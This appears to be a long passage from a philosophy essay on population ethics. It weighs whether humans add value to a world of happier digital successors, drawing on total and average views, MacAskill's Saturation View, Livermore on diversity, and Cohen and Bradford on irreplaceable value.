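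The other estimate depends on how quickly people run out of uses for extra resources. If their benefit also rose in proportion to the resources, 0.01% of the resources would be worth only 0.01% as much to them as the whole. But 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people might have no use for more, in which case they would lose nothing by the compromise.

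A less favourable assumption is that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to people. The Sun's whole output is 9.3 such increases above the sunlight the Earth now receives, and the small share is 5.3 above it, so the small share would be worth 57% as much. The percentage rises if there are more resources to divide. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that humanity could ever reach about 20 billion galaxies. If each had 100 billion stars like the Sun, the small share would be worth about 87% as much as the whole. The estimate of 90% is therefore reasonable for a civilisation spread across the universe, but optimistic for one with a single star.

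On the total view, a small percentage of a huge total can still be a great loss. Bostrom estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10^52 simulated lives of a hundred years each. Setting aside 0.01% of its resources for humans could mean giving up 10^48 of those lives. Someone who wanted the highest possible total would not do this unless humans were useful or taking their share would cause a damaging conflict.

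The compromise is most attractive before anyone knows who will be in control. If humans and super-beneficiaries each had an even chance of getting everything, each side could expect half of what it wanted, whereas the compromise would give one side 99.99% and the other perhaps 90%. But super-beneficiaries who were already in control would not have this reason to share.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that the agreement would be harder to keep than to describe. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They also ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent, since many people would object to parents who shaped their children's wishes so precisely.

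### When most lives are in the background

According to Greaves and Ord, the total view suggests that humanity's continuation is extremely important, while the average view suggests that it hardly matters. Tarsney and Thomas show that this contrast can largely disappear when there is a large enough background population, meaning beings who will exist at the same levels of welfare whatever we choose.

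The reason is a fact about averages. If N background beings have an average welfare of b, adding n beings with an average welfare of w changes the overall average by

n × (w − b) / (N + n)

When N is far larger than n, dividing by N + n is almost the same as dividing by N, whichever option we choose. The average view then ranks the options by n × (w − b), which is the critical-level formula with b as the critical level.

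In the earlier example, adding two humans to four machines lowered the average from 2 to 1.67. If there are also 100 background beings with a welfare of zero, adding the humans raises the average from about 0.077 to 0.094. More than four such beings would reverse the original verdict.

Real background populations may be enormous. Tarsney and Thomas assume that 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that makes 6.6 × 10^17 mammals, compared with fewer than 10^10 people alive today. Even if a mouse counts for less than a person, because each animal is weighted by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, the background is still equivalent to about 10^13 people.

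The size of the background population greatly affects how much the average view values the future. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's calculations, people today have a welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people will have a welfare of 2 unless a catastrophe prevents them from existing. With no background population, a sacrifice of 2% of everyone's welfare today would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 100 to be worthwhile on the average view. With a background of 10^13 beings at welfare zero, a cut of one in 200,000 would be enough. With 10^20 such beings, a cut of one in a billion would be enough, as it is on the critical-level view.

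Variable value views, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, also converge on a critical-level view. Several theories that penalise inequality likewise converge on prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to gains for the worse off.

None of this makes humans in particular more valuable. The catastrophe in these calculations is a drastic fall in the number of future beings, and happy machines could keep the number up as well as humans could. Whether humans improve the world would also depend on the average welfare of background beings. That average is probably near zero if most of them are small animals that die young. If most belong to distant alien civilisations with a welfare of 1.5, adding humans with a welfare of 1 makes the world worse.

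Someone who finds this absurd could ignore beings they can't affect and average welfare only over future beings. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this approach can make people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Ann can create either a person with welfare 0 who will die before Bob chooses, or a person with welfare −1 who will live after he chooses. Bob will then create either three people with welfare 5 each or one person with welfare 6.

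If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that person and create the one at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she creates the miserable person, Bob will create the three at 5 to dilute the misery, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the miserable person, though both would prefer a world with the person at 0 and the three at 5.

### Animal suffering

The examples so far leave out what humans do to other animals. Suppose each of the two extra humans eats meat from farm animals whose lives have a combined welfare of −1.5. Even if the humans take nothing from the machines, adding them lowers the total from 8 to 7 instead of raising it to 10.

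The philosopher Todd May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, thinks that something like this may be true of humanity. In the column, reprinted by Gulf News, he argues that people harm animals on a vast scale through climate change, the spread of human settlement and factory farming, and he sees no reason to expect this to diminish soon. He accepts that art, science and an advanced capacity for wonder would disappear with humanity, and that the world would be poorer for it.

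To weigh human culture against the suffering people cause animals, May asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare. He answers that even one innocent person would be too many. He concludes that the animals' suffering outweighs human culture unless animals matter far less than people. Human extinction might therefore be both a tragedy and a good thing. He doesn't think this implies that living people should kill themselves, because they have much to lose, unlike future people who never exist.

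May called these thoughts "very preliminary" in a later book quoted by Delight Springs (2026). The Shakespeare test weighs suffering mainly against culture, but a theory that counts only welfare would also count the happiness of billions of people, whether or not they read Shakespeare. May could still be right, since farm animals greatly outnumber people, but he would need to compare how well human lives go with how badly animal lives go.

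Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why people shouldn't just stop destroying the world instead of dying out. This is a good reply to the question of what people should aim for, because a humanity without factory farms would be better than extinction or the present situation. It is a weaker reply if May is right that people won't stop. Post-human successors might also make the decision for people, by letting them stay but closing the farms.

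Wild animals complicate May's case further. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the average welfare of wild animals is slightly below zero, since so many die soon after birth. If so, cutting down a forest could raise total welfare because fewer animals would be born there. May admits that nature is hardly peaceful, but he counts the loss of ecosystems against humanity. On the total view, that loss counts against humanity only if the animals' lives are worth living or people make them worse.

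### Agony that nothing can outweigh

In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the philosopher Roger Crisp argues that extinction might be better even if the world contains far more happiness than suffering. He imagines an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless you deflect it. Borrowing a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, he asks whether you would choose to live through every painful and pleasant experience that would follow if life continued, and answers that he would not.

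Crisp then considers an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much pleasure as you like. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for that hour. If that is right, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. He claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves more attention.

This departs from the total view, which puts pleasure and pain on a single scale. One way to turn Crisp's suggestion into a rule is to rank worlds by how much extreme agony they contain, and to consider everything else only if they contain the same amount. Under this rule, if humans can suffer such agony and machines can't, a world with only the four machines would be better than one that also had humans, even if the humans took up no resources and only one in a million of them ever suffered it.

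The *Irish Times* column *Ideas in philosophy on human extinction are toxic seeds* criticises Crisp and cites research across cultures showing that suffering does not dominate people's lives. But Crisp's argument requires only that some people suffer terribly, so it could hold even if most people are happy.

A stronger objection is that a series of small steps in intensity connects torture to a faint headache. At each step, a slightly milder pain that lasts ten times as long seems worse than the pain before it. If that is true at every step, a long enough headache is worse than an hour of torture, and ordinary pleasures can presumably outweigh a headache. To resist this, Crisp would have to say that somewhere in the series a tiny drop in intensity matters more than any increase in length. He seems willing to consider this, since he notes that some people would accept an eternal headache to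 avoid a year of agony.

People also accept a tiny risk of being trapped in a burning car when they drive to dinner with friends. If no good could outweigh agony, it is hard to see how a dinner could justify even a tiny risk of it. Crisp could answer that people don't appreciate what they are risking. He quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour and said that once her pains had gone, she could not recover them even in memory.

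Even if agony outweighs everything else, it doesn't follow that the world would be better if only humans disappeared. Wild animals would presumably go on suffering, whereas if humans stayed, they might one day find ways to help them. Crisp's suggestion implies that a world with humans would be better if they prevented more agony than they caused or endured.

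## Theories that count variety among lives

On the total, average and critical-level views, a world would be neither better nor worse if copies of one equally happy machine replaced every human in it. Some philosophers disagree because they think many different good lives are better than the same life repeated. If they are right, humans might improve a world of successors even on a theory on which only conscious beings matter.

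### Variety and Homogeneity

The philosopher William MacAskill defends this idea in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. In Variety, a vast number of individuals have very good lives, and hardly any two are alike in body, personality, interests or achievements. The best of these lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity contains the same number of individuals, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety and lives the same life.

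MacAskill thinks Variety is better. He calls the general claim the Value of Variety: other things equal, many different excellent lives are better than the same number of copies of one excellent life. But two principles that most theories of population ethics accept imply the opposite:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same beings, and some are better off in one of them while nobody is worse off, that world is better.
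- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of beings at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains only a monk, a chemist and a dancer.

| World | Who lives in it | Their welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | A monk, a chemist and a dancer | 8, 9, 10 |
| Improved Variety | The same three people, still living different lives | 10, 10, 10 |
| Homogeneity | Three copies of the dancer | 10, 10, 10 |

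Improved Variety is better than Variety by Pareto, because the monk and the chemist gain and the dancer loses nothing. Improved Variety and Homogeneity are equally good by Anonymity, because the numbers are the same. So Homogeneity must be better than Variety.

Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the principles. Giving up Anonymity is enough to block this argument, but Pareto can still conflict with valuing variety. If the monk and the chemist gradually became just like the dancer and were slightly happier for it, Pareto would imply that the change was an improvement, however much variety was lost. MacAskill therefore accepts both principles only for worlds that contain the same kinds of life.

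Nobody has yet faced such a clear choice, because governments that forced people to live alike usually made them unhappy too. Digital minds could change that, because their designers could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then run as many copies as the resources allowed. On a theory on which only welfare levels matter, this would be the best use of the resources.

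Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, describes a similar choice with ordinary humans. A society is sending ships to other stars, each to found a colony of about a million people raised from frozen embryos. It can build more ships if they all carry genetically identical embryos than if each carries its own. Identical colonies might all fail in the same way, and colonists might think less of their projects if they knew that other colonies were repeating them. Livermore removes these practical concerns by assuming that the identical colonies would produce more welfare even after allowing for the risk, and that the colonists don't mind having copies. Livermore still thinks there is some reason to prefer the smaller number of unique colonies.

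Readers of MacAskill's example may wonder who the identical dancers could be friends with, and dislike Homogeneity because it sounds lonely. Livermore's example avoids this distraction because each colony has a million different people who can fall in love and argue with one another, and the copies are light years away.

### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill's first argument appeals to intuition. He imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything a human has ever felt. It never happens, because another moment would be very slightly better and take the same resources to produce, so the world contains endless repetitions of that one instead. This feels to MacAskill like a tremendous loss. Some of that feeling may come from imagining oneself as the person who misses out, although nobody in that world does.

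He also argues from what people would want in their own lives. Someone who could live for a very long time would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they would never get bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by imagining that they will live through every life in it, which is the test Crisp applies to his asteroid. If variety is good within a life, and we should judge the world as if it were one long life, then variety across lives is good too.

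Paolo Lammens, commenting on a forum summary of the theory, MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), replies that nobody can really imagine never being bored. He thinks people choose the varied life because they are still picturing the boredom that the example rules out. If variety makes a life more enjoyable, that life's welfare already includes the gain, so giving variety extra value would count it twice.

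Boredom doesn't explain every case, though. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) considers a 25-year-old who can either live to 75 or take a gamble with equal chances of living to 125 and dying at once. Both options offer fifty more years on average, but Chappell thinks the 25-year-old should choose to live to 75. Most of what people want from life, such as raising a family, fits into the first fifty years, so the next fifty add less even if they are just as pleasant. The value of one part of a life can therefore depend on what the other parts contain. It is less clear that this applies to the world, because the world, unlike a life, doesn't belong to someone who has hopes for the whole of it.

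A third argument starts from the idea that some things seem to matter more the first time. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole first was a greater achievement than reaching it thousandth. MacAskill suggests that experiences might also matter more the first time. But people admire the original *David* partly for the skill and invention it took. If sculptors on two planets that never made contact carved the same statue, the second sculptor would not obviously have achieved less.

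The fourth argument is that valuing variety helps solve other problems in population ethics. The strength of this argument depends on how well the resulting theory works.

MacAskill grants that variety is also useful, because it helps people discover things and is a sensible precaution for anyone unsure what is valuable. He still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for this. In *The Saturation View*, a later post that answers readers' comments, he accepts that his theory will probably not persuade people who see nothing wrong with Homogeneity.

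### A mind that is never bored

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky had already imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It uses everything within its reach to replay one highly optimised experience forever. He argues that leaving out a single value could make the future almost worthless. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he counts boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three values whose loss would matter most. He accepts some repetition, since nobody would want to be bored by breathing.

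Katja Grace replies that it doesn't seem very hard to specify a future much better than the one Yudkowsky describes. A person writing out a list of human values might forget boredom, but she expects a machine that learned values from examples to make smaller mistakes, much as a program that learned from photographs is unlikely to leave the nostrils off a face. Her reply makes Yudkowsky's future seem less likely, but it doesn't show how bad it would be.

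The answer depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. Chappell proposes that the more alike things are, the less they count for together. He leaves open whether an exact copy adds a little value or none, and he doesn't list which differences matter, though he thinks a difference in goals matters more than one in hair colour. As a test for readers who are unsure, he imagines a digital person about to split into 100 successors, of whom 95 will have exactly the same future and five will each have a different one. The person can improve either the future that the 95 share or the futures of the other five. Choosing the five would suggest caring a great deal about variety.

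### The Saturation View

MacAskill and Tarsney turn this idea into a formula. They imagine a map of every possible type of experience, with similar types close together. An experience's type includes everything about what it is like, such as whether it is awe or amusement and whether it involves sight or sound, but not how good it is.

Each good experience shines a light on its own place on the map and on the places nearby, and better experiences shine more strongly. The total light falling on a place is its intensity. A place's illumination rises with its intensity, but each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and illumination never passes a fixed ceiling. Bad experiences light a second copy of the map in the same way. The value of the world is the total illumination of the good map minus that of the bad one.

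The Forethought draft illustrates this with a map of only nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The middle cell is for experiences with a welfare within 0.01 of zero, and these light only their own cell. Each of the other experiences spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The illumination of a cell is

illumination = intensity / (intensity + 1)

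Suppose there are two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6, and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Red is in a corner and purple is beside it in the middle of an edge. The red experiences spread 8 units over four cells, giving each 2, and the purple one spreads 6 units over six cells, giving each 1. Red's four cells are also among purple's six, so four cells have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1:

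good illumination = 4 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 4

Turquoise is in another corner, so its 4 units of suffering give four cells an intensity of 1:

bad illumination = 4 × 1/2 = 2

The value of the world is 4 − 2 = 2. If all the experiences were of the same type, they could light at most six cells, so the value would stay below 6 however many copies there were. With enough good experiences of every type, the value could get arbitrarily close to 9.

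The draft's appendix gives the general version. If experience i has type t_i and welfare u_i, the intensity at a point s on the map is

I(s) = Σ f(|u_i|) × κ(d(t_i, s) / R(|u_i|))

with separate sums for good experiences (I⁺) and bad ones (I⁻). Here d is the distance between two types and R is how far an experience's light reaches. The function κ falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach. The function f turns welfare into intensity, and in the simplest version it leaves the number unchanged. The value of a world is then

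V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

where φ is the concave function, which rises from 0 towards 1, and C(s) sets how much a fully lit point is worth. The measure μ gives the size of each part of the map, and ∫ adds up the results over all of it. C has a finite total, so there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

MacAskill adds two assumptions about a realistic map. First, each experience lights only a tiny part of it, so a nearly perfect world might need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Yudkowsky's mind, with its single experience, would then achieve almost none of the possible value. Second, φ is almost a straight line until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. A second copy of a blissful experience is therefore worth nearly as much as the first, and in everyday cases the theory gives much the same results as the total view.

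### Lives barely worth living

The Repugnant Conclusion is that enough lives barely worth living can be better than any world of excellent ones. Parfit found an argument for it that does not assume the total view. The argument starts with a world of excellent lives. The first step makes everyone in it slightly happier and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The second step raises total welfare and shares it equally. Each step looks like an improvement, but if the added group is large enough, everyone ends up with a life barely worth living.

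MacAskill accepts the first step but rejects the second when it destroys variety. On the nine-cell map, suppose that each of the eight outer types has 10^49 experiences with a welfare of 10. The world's value is already very close to 9. The first step adds 10^100 experiences with a welfare of 0.001, which brightens the middle cell and makes the world slightly better. The second step shares welfare out until every experience is barely good. That would leave the outer cells dark, and the middle cell can never be worth more than 1.

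The argument depends on the ceiling, because if illumination grew ever more slowly but without limit, enough barely good experiences would eventually outweigh the excellent ones. It also depends on barely good experiences being confined to a small part of the map. Lammens calls this assumption wishful thinking, since barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones.

MacAskill gives two defences. He doubts that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, can be only barely pleasant. He also says that the map can record which kinds of variety are worth having, rather than match an independent standard of similarity. On this view, if the Repugnant Conclusion seems wrong, that is evidence that barely good lives contain little of that variety. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the project for fitting its map to its makers' moral intuitions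 in this way.

Fitting a theory to intuitions is normal in ethics, but it limits what we can prove with the theory. If we shape the map so that the Repugnant Conclusion comes out false, the map gives us no new reason to reject it. We also can't use the map to find out whether humans differ from their successors in a way that matters, because we would have to decide that before drawing it.

The theory also allows one version of the conclusion. A life can contain great joys and miseries that almost cancel out. MacAskill prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, so a vast population of such lives could cover much of the range of possible experiences. He doesn't find this repugnant. Chappell is similarly untroubled by a world of modest lives that each contribute something distinctive. He thinks much of the horror of Parfit's example comes from picturing the same dull life repeated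 endlessly.

### Humans among the machines

A simpler formula shows what this kind of theory implies for humans. Divide the map into regions that do not light one another, and let the value of each region be

value = 1 − e^(−x)

where x is the total welfare in the region and e is about 2.718. Each region can be worth almost 1 but never more. As in the earlier example, there are four units of resources, and each can support either a machine with a welfare of 2 or a human with a welfare of 1. A unit could also support some cockroaches with a combined welfare of 0.01, assuming they feel anything.

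| Use of the four units | Welfare in each region | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Four machines | 8 | 1.00 |
| Two machines and two humans, in separate regions | 4 and 2 | 1.85 |
| Two machines and two humans, in the same region | 6 | Just under 1.00 |
| Three machines and one human, in separate regions | 6 and 1 | 1.63 |
| Three machines and cockroaches, in separate regions | 6 and 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Two machines of one kind and two of another | 4 and 4 | 1.96 |

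On the total view, four machines were better than an even split between humans and machines. When variety also counts, the split is much better if human experience is different enough to have its own region. If humans and machines share a region, the four machines are very slightly better, because variety no longer makes up for the lost welfare.

The formula also separates humans from cockroaches, which the measures of pure diversity could not reliably do. A unit spent on a human adds 0.63, while a unit spent on cockroaches adds only 0.01, because both differ from the machines but difference counts only to the extent that a life goes well. This answers the cockroach analogy well as long as human lives go fairly well by the standards of the time. If successors could make minds so happy that a human's welfare was about 0.01 by comparison, humans would add as little as the cockroaches do here.

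The last row shows that newly invented minds are as much of a problem here as they were for diversity. A second kind of machine would open up its own region and be happier there than humans are in theirs. The case for humans is strongest when successors have resources to spare and have already lit the easier regions. Only experiences like ours can light the human region, so a world close to the best possible would have to include some.

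The example sets the ceiling very low, whereas MacAskill thinks it is probably far beyond any ordinary population. If each region could be worth up to 1,000 and filled up correspondingly slowly, four machines would score 7.97 and the even split only 5.99. Variety would then not favour humans until there were vast numbers of similar machines, which could take a long time. Until then, variety would give a young civilisation of successors little reason to keep humans.

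People who have already died count as well. If past humans had contributed 4 units of welfare to the human region, two more humans would add only 0.02 to the value of the world instead of 0.86. With a very high ceiling, this effect is small, because everyone who has ever lived would have brought the region only slightly closer to the ceiling. But the reason to keep humans would still weaken as more of them lived, and eventually more humans would add almost nothing.

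The answer also depends on whether the theory counts experiences or whole lives. If it counts experiences, successors might supply the human variety themselves by having human experiences, such as homesickness or the taste of coffee, without any humans. Livermore would rather count whole lives, partly because he doubts that anyone can separate one experience from the rest of a life. He imagines two worlds in which three people have the experiences X, Y and Z three times each. In one world, everyone has one of each. In the other, Abe has one of each, Betty has X once and Y twice, and Caleb has X once and Z twice. The experiences are equally varied in both, but only the second world contains different lives. If the theory counts lives, a successor would have to live something like an entire human life to replace one, and it would then be hard to say that humans had gone.

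The same reasoning counts against a future without successors, so someone who accepts this case for humans should want non-human minds to exist too. MacAskill points out that even a joyful and very diverse future would miss most of the possible value if all its inhabitants were human or derived from humans, because it would contain no AI-like or alien-like lives. Livermore also sees variety as a reason to create new kinds of mind, although the risks might outweigh it. He adds that if varied experience is valuable, the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss.

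### Very bad worlds

The theory is least convincing about suffering. MacAskill compares Diverse Hell, where everyone endures a different form of torture, with Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He thinks Diverse Hell is worse, but he is less sure of this than of Variety. Livermore thinks rarity should not affect how bad suffering is. Baum and Owe tentatively prefer one type of pain to three, which is closer to MacAskill's view.

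One option is to give goodness a ceiling but let suffering add up without limit. Enough lives barely worse than nothing could then outweigh the best possible world. This would also bring back what MacAskill calls fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of something enormous enough matters more than anything certain. People would have to devote themselves to preventing even the smallest risk of the worst outcomes.

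The other option is to give suffering a ceiling too, which leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose a region of the bad map already contains 10 units of agony. Under the formula 1 − e^(−x), doubling this to 20 units would make the world worse by only about 0.00005, while a single experience with a welfare of 0.01 in a previously empty region would make it better by about 0.01. Causing the extra agony to create that one mild pleasure would therefore improve the world.

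Hardly anyone could accept this. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's summary, points out that torture is just as bad for its victim even if similar torture has already happened. The Forethought draft calls the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. MacAskill replies that some version of the problem affects every theory that limits how bad things can get, at least if people choose whatever has the best result on average. He also suggests setting the limit so high that only astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers could approach it.

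Chappell notes that if most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, his principle implies that their suffering is less bad in total than it seems, a result he finds "somewhat disconcerting". With a high enough ceiling the discount would be tiny, but any discount would still be a mistake.

In his replies to comments, MacAskill suggests that the map might have many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than a Uniform Hell with the same amount of suffering. But if suffering still had a ceiling, the other problem would become more common, because burns and toothaches would count as the same type of experience, and burns would reduce the weight of every later toothache.

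Livermore treats variety as a separate good, to be weighed against total welfare and fairness, rather than as part of how welfare counts. This avoids discounting repeated suffering, because the thousandth identical torture or joy counts as much as the first. But his approach has no ceiling to block the Repugnant Conclusion, and he accepts that a version of it may remain.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety in Variety. Moving there from Homogeneity makes someone's life worse and nobody's better, and all we could tell that person is that the universe is now more varied.

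MacAskill replies that the Value of Variety is a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each individual. Anyone who thinks that nothing can make the world better without benefiting someone must also deny that art, knowledge or nature has value of its own. He compares the complaint to a moment in a varied life complaining that it isn't the best moment possible. But the moments in a varied life all belong to one person, who has that variety, whereas no one has all the lives in a varied universe.

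Another critic sharpens Thornley's point by imagining two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world. Only an imaginary onlooker who sees into both rooms could prefer the world with the massage. The critic calls this onlooker a "reified referent", a fiction that people treat as if it had interests. The critic also finds it suspicious that the things people credit with impersonal value, such as beauty and wilderness, are all pleasant to think about, which is what we would expect if people were projecting their own pleasure onto the world.

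Adding up welfare might seem to need an onlooker too, since nobody feels the total. The critic answers that somebody feels every part of it. Chappell gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Suppose we could create a large, happy population and decide not to. On the total view, the outcome is worse, but not for anyone, because the people who would have benefited never exist. Total utilitarians therefore already accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody, so they can't reject the value of variety just because losing variety might be worse for nobody.

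They can still point out that each of the missing lives would have been good for the person living it, while the missing variety would not have been good for anyone. The sealed rooms isolate this difference, so they are probably the best test of whether a person values variety among lives. Someone who doesn't care which of the two worlds exists has little reason to think that humans would improve a world of equally happy successors merely by being different.

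Those who do care about variety need not value everything that is varied. On both MacAskill's and Livermore's views, only conscious beings can make a world better. Livermore sees no moral difference between Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds if nobody ever lives in either, so he can value human variety without valuing an unseen cave of crystals.

### Rare lives and equal treatment

A commenter named Vitalik worries that the theory favours inequality. If a billion people have equally good, similar lives, it might be better to give any extra resources to one of them, because the world has no wealthy tycoons yet. MacAskill replies that welfare is not part of an experience's type, so making someone richer or happier adds variety only if it also changes what their life is like. With variety held fixed, inequality never makes the world better, and on one version of the theory it makes the world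 worse. But he accepts that an unequal world can sometimes be better because it is more varied, just as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal one without any.

In a harder case from Livermore, a doctor has enough medicine to save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. Variety is a reason to save the small group, but this seems to conflict with respecting everyone equally. Livermore suggests that equal respect may matter more here, and that variety could matter more in decisions about who comes into existence, such as which couples a clinic gives a scarce fertility treatment. MacAskill's main reason for counting experiences instead of lives is similar. A theory that counted lives would favour helping people with unusual lives even when people with ordinary ones were worse off and would gain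 more.

A rule that favours rare lives would greatly benefit humans in a world with a few thousand of us and a trillion near-identical machines. But if someone built the first conscious machine today, the rule would work against us, because there are more than eight billion humans. It would give the machine's happiness more weight than that of any one person.

Variety could also be a reason to leave hardships in place. Livermore considers a programme that would protect wild animals by giving their predators vegetarian food and toys. He thinks it might leave the animals half-tame and their experiences less varied, which would count against it even if it reduced suffering very cheaply. Successors could use the same reasoning to oppose curing human diseases or ending human wars, much like Bostrom's visitors who want to preserve Earth's death squads. But since Livermore does not count suffering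 itself as valuable variety, they would have to show that the cure or peace would make people's good experiences more alike.

### A universe that may already be full

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on which similar lives exist elsewhere, including in the distant past and on other planets. Häberli finds it very hard to accept that a deeply happy life could add almost nothing because of strangers in another galaxy. MacAskill answers that distant beings make a difference only if they have an enormous number of experiences very similar to ours. He thinks that if someone had already created trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt, it would be natural to prefer making something new.

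But Tarsney and Thomas note that our biosphere may be one of infinitely many. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible type of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. On these theories, nothing anyone did could then make the world better or worse, because the variety would already be complete. The total view has trouble with infinite worlds too, because adding to an infinite sum leaves it infinite.

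The Forethought draft concedes that we may well live in such a world. It suggests measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include different sizes of infinity and quantities smaller than any positive fraction. Even a fully lit region could then become brighter by an infinitely small amount, so saving a life would still be an improvement.

This means such actions still matter, but which action matters more could depend on how common each kind of experience is across the universe. If human-like beings were far more common elsewhere than beings like our successors, adding more humans would do less good than adding more successors, and nobody on Earth could find out whether this was the case. We could avoid this problem by ignoring everything we can't affect, but Tarsney and Thomas's example of Ann and Bob shows how people who do this may end up working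 against others who share their values.

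## Humanity as something irreplaceable

Some philosophers think humanity is valuable as the particular thing it is, much as a wedding ring can be. A widow who has lost hers wants that ring back, and a finer one wouldn't replace it. If humans instead matter because they add variety, happiness or interest to the world, anything that adds more of these could take their place.

This would answer the objection that successors could make something more interesting out of the matter and energy humans use. The widow can agree that the jeweller's ring is finer and still deny that it makes up for her loss. Someone who values humanity in particular can say the same about whatever might replace it.

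The idea may also explain why extinction seems worse than a great many deaths. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. This might matter because survival allows a vast number of further happy lives. Another explanation is that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists and that people should conserve.

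### Cohen on keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when better ones could replace them. He gave three reasons. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it has. They can also value it for its connection with them, as Cohen valued an old eraser that he would not have swapped for another of the same shape and colour. Finally, he thought people should accept some things as given.

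Applied to humanity, the argument from particular value runs:

1. Humanity exists and has intrinsic value.
2. Anyone who would happily replace an intrinsically valuable thing with a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for value.
3. It is a mistake to treat an intrinsically valuable thing as a mere container.
4. Therefore, there is reason to keep humanity even if something slightly better could replace it.

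Cohen's own example was a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, doubts the second premise. Suppose you treasure a dress because Princess Diana wore it, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses. You may have little to regret, even though you never thought of the first dress as a mere container for value. Nebel also thinks Cohen's principle covers too many things, because nobody has a reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available, or to make a sandcastle last forever, even if both are valuable for their own sake.

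Nebel's alternative is based on what is good for the thing itself. If a woman is worth caring about for her own sake, we have reason to want her life to go well, and it will usually go better if she goes on living. Many philosophers hold that existing can't be better for a person than never having existed, and on that view, creating someone else doesn't make up for her death. This gives us strong reason to protect the people alive now, but it extends to humanity as a whole only if humanity, like a person, can fare well or badly. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems, sculptures and friendships can, but doesn't insist on it.

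Cohen's bias is also limited. In the earlier island example, humans added 10 units of interest to the world and successors could have added 15. Someone who gave humans a bonus of 8 for already being there would keep them. If successors could add 1,000 units, a bonus of 8 would make no difference. So Cohen has a good answer to the claim that something more interesting could replace us, but a weaker one if the replacement would be vastly better. He accepted that his view would sometimes mean giving up value, and called it "an expensive taste".

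Philosophy Etc (2008) objects that Cohen has turned a bias toward existing things into a principle. People would not wish for a world in which they had better relationships with different friends and family, but this may show only that love distorts their preferences. Cohen thinks people should cherish existing things even without a personal connection to them. If he is wrong, and only attachment justifies the bias, successors who felt no attachment to humans would have no reason to share it.

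His principle also favours whatever happens to exist. Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen wanted to preserve, turns itself into a Christian rock record label. If the label has some value of its own, the principle gives a reason to keep it but none to bring back the old college. Likewise, if successors had replaced humans a century ago, the principle would now give a reason to keep them.

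### Bradford on uniqueness

Humanity is unique on Earth, but that may not make it valuable. Gwen Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, points out that every snowflake is said to be unique, and that a toothbrush accidentally made in the shape of a corkscrew is not precious. If uniqueness did add value, there would be some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius violins, or to destroy life on another planet to keep Earth special. Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to do either.

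Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, argues that a thing's value is irreplaceable only if a feature that nothing new could acquire is central to explaining why the thing is good. If the Sistine Chapel fell down, artists might build a better one, but not one that Michelangelo had painted. The feature has to be central to the explanation because almost everything has some feature of this kind. A dirty penny has a history of scratches that no other coin will ever share, but those scratches don't make it valuable.

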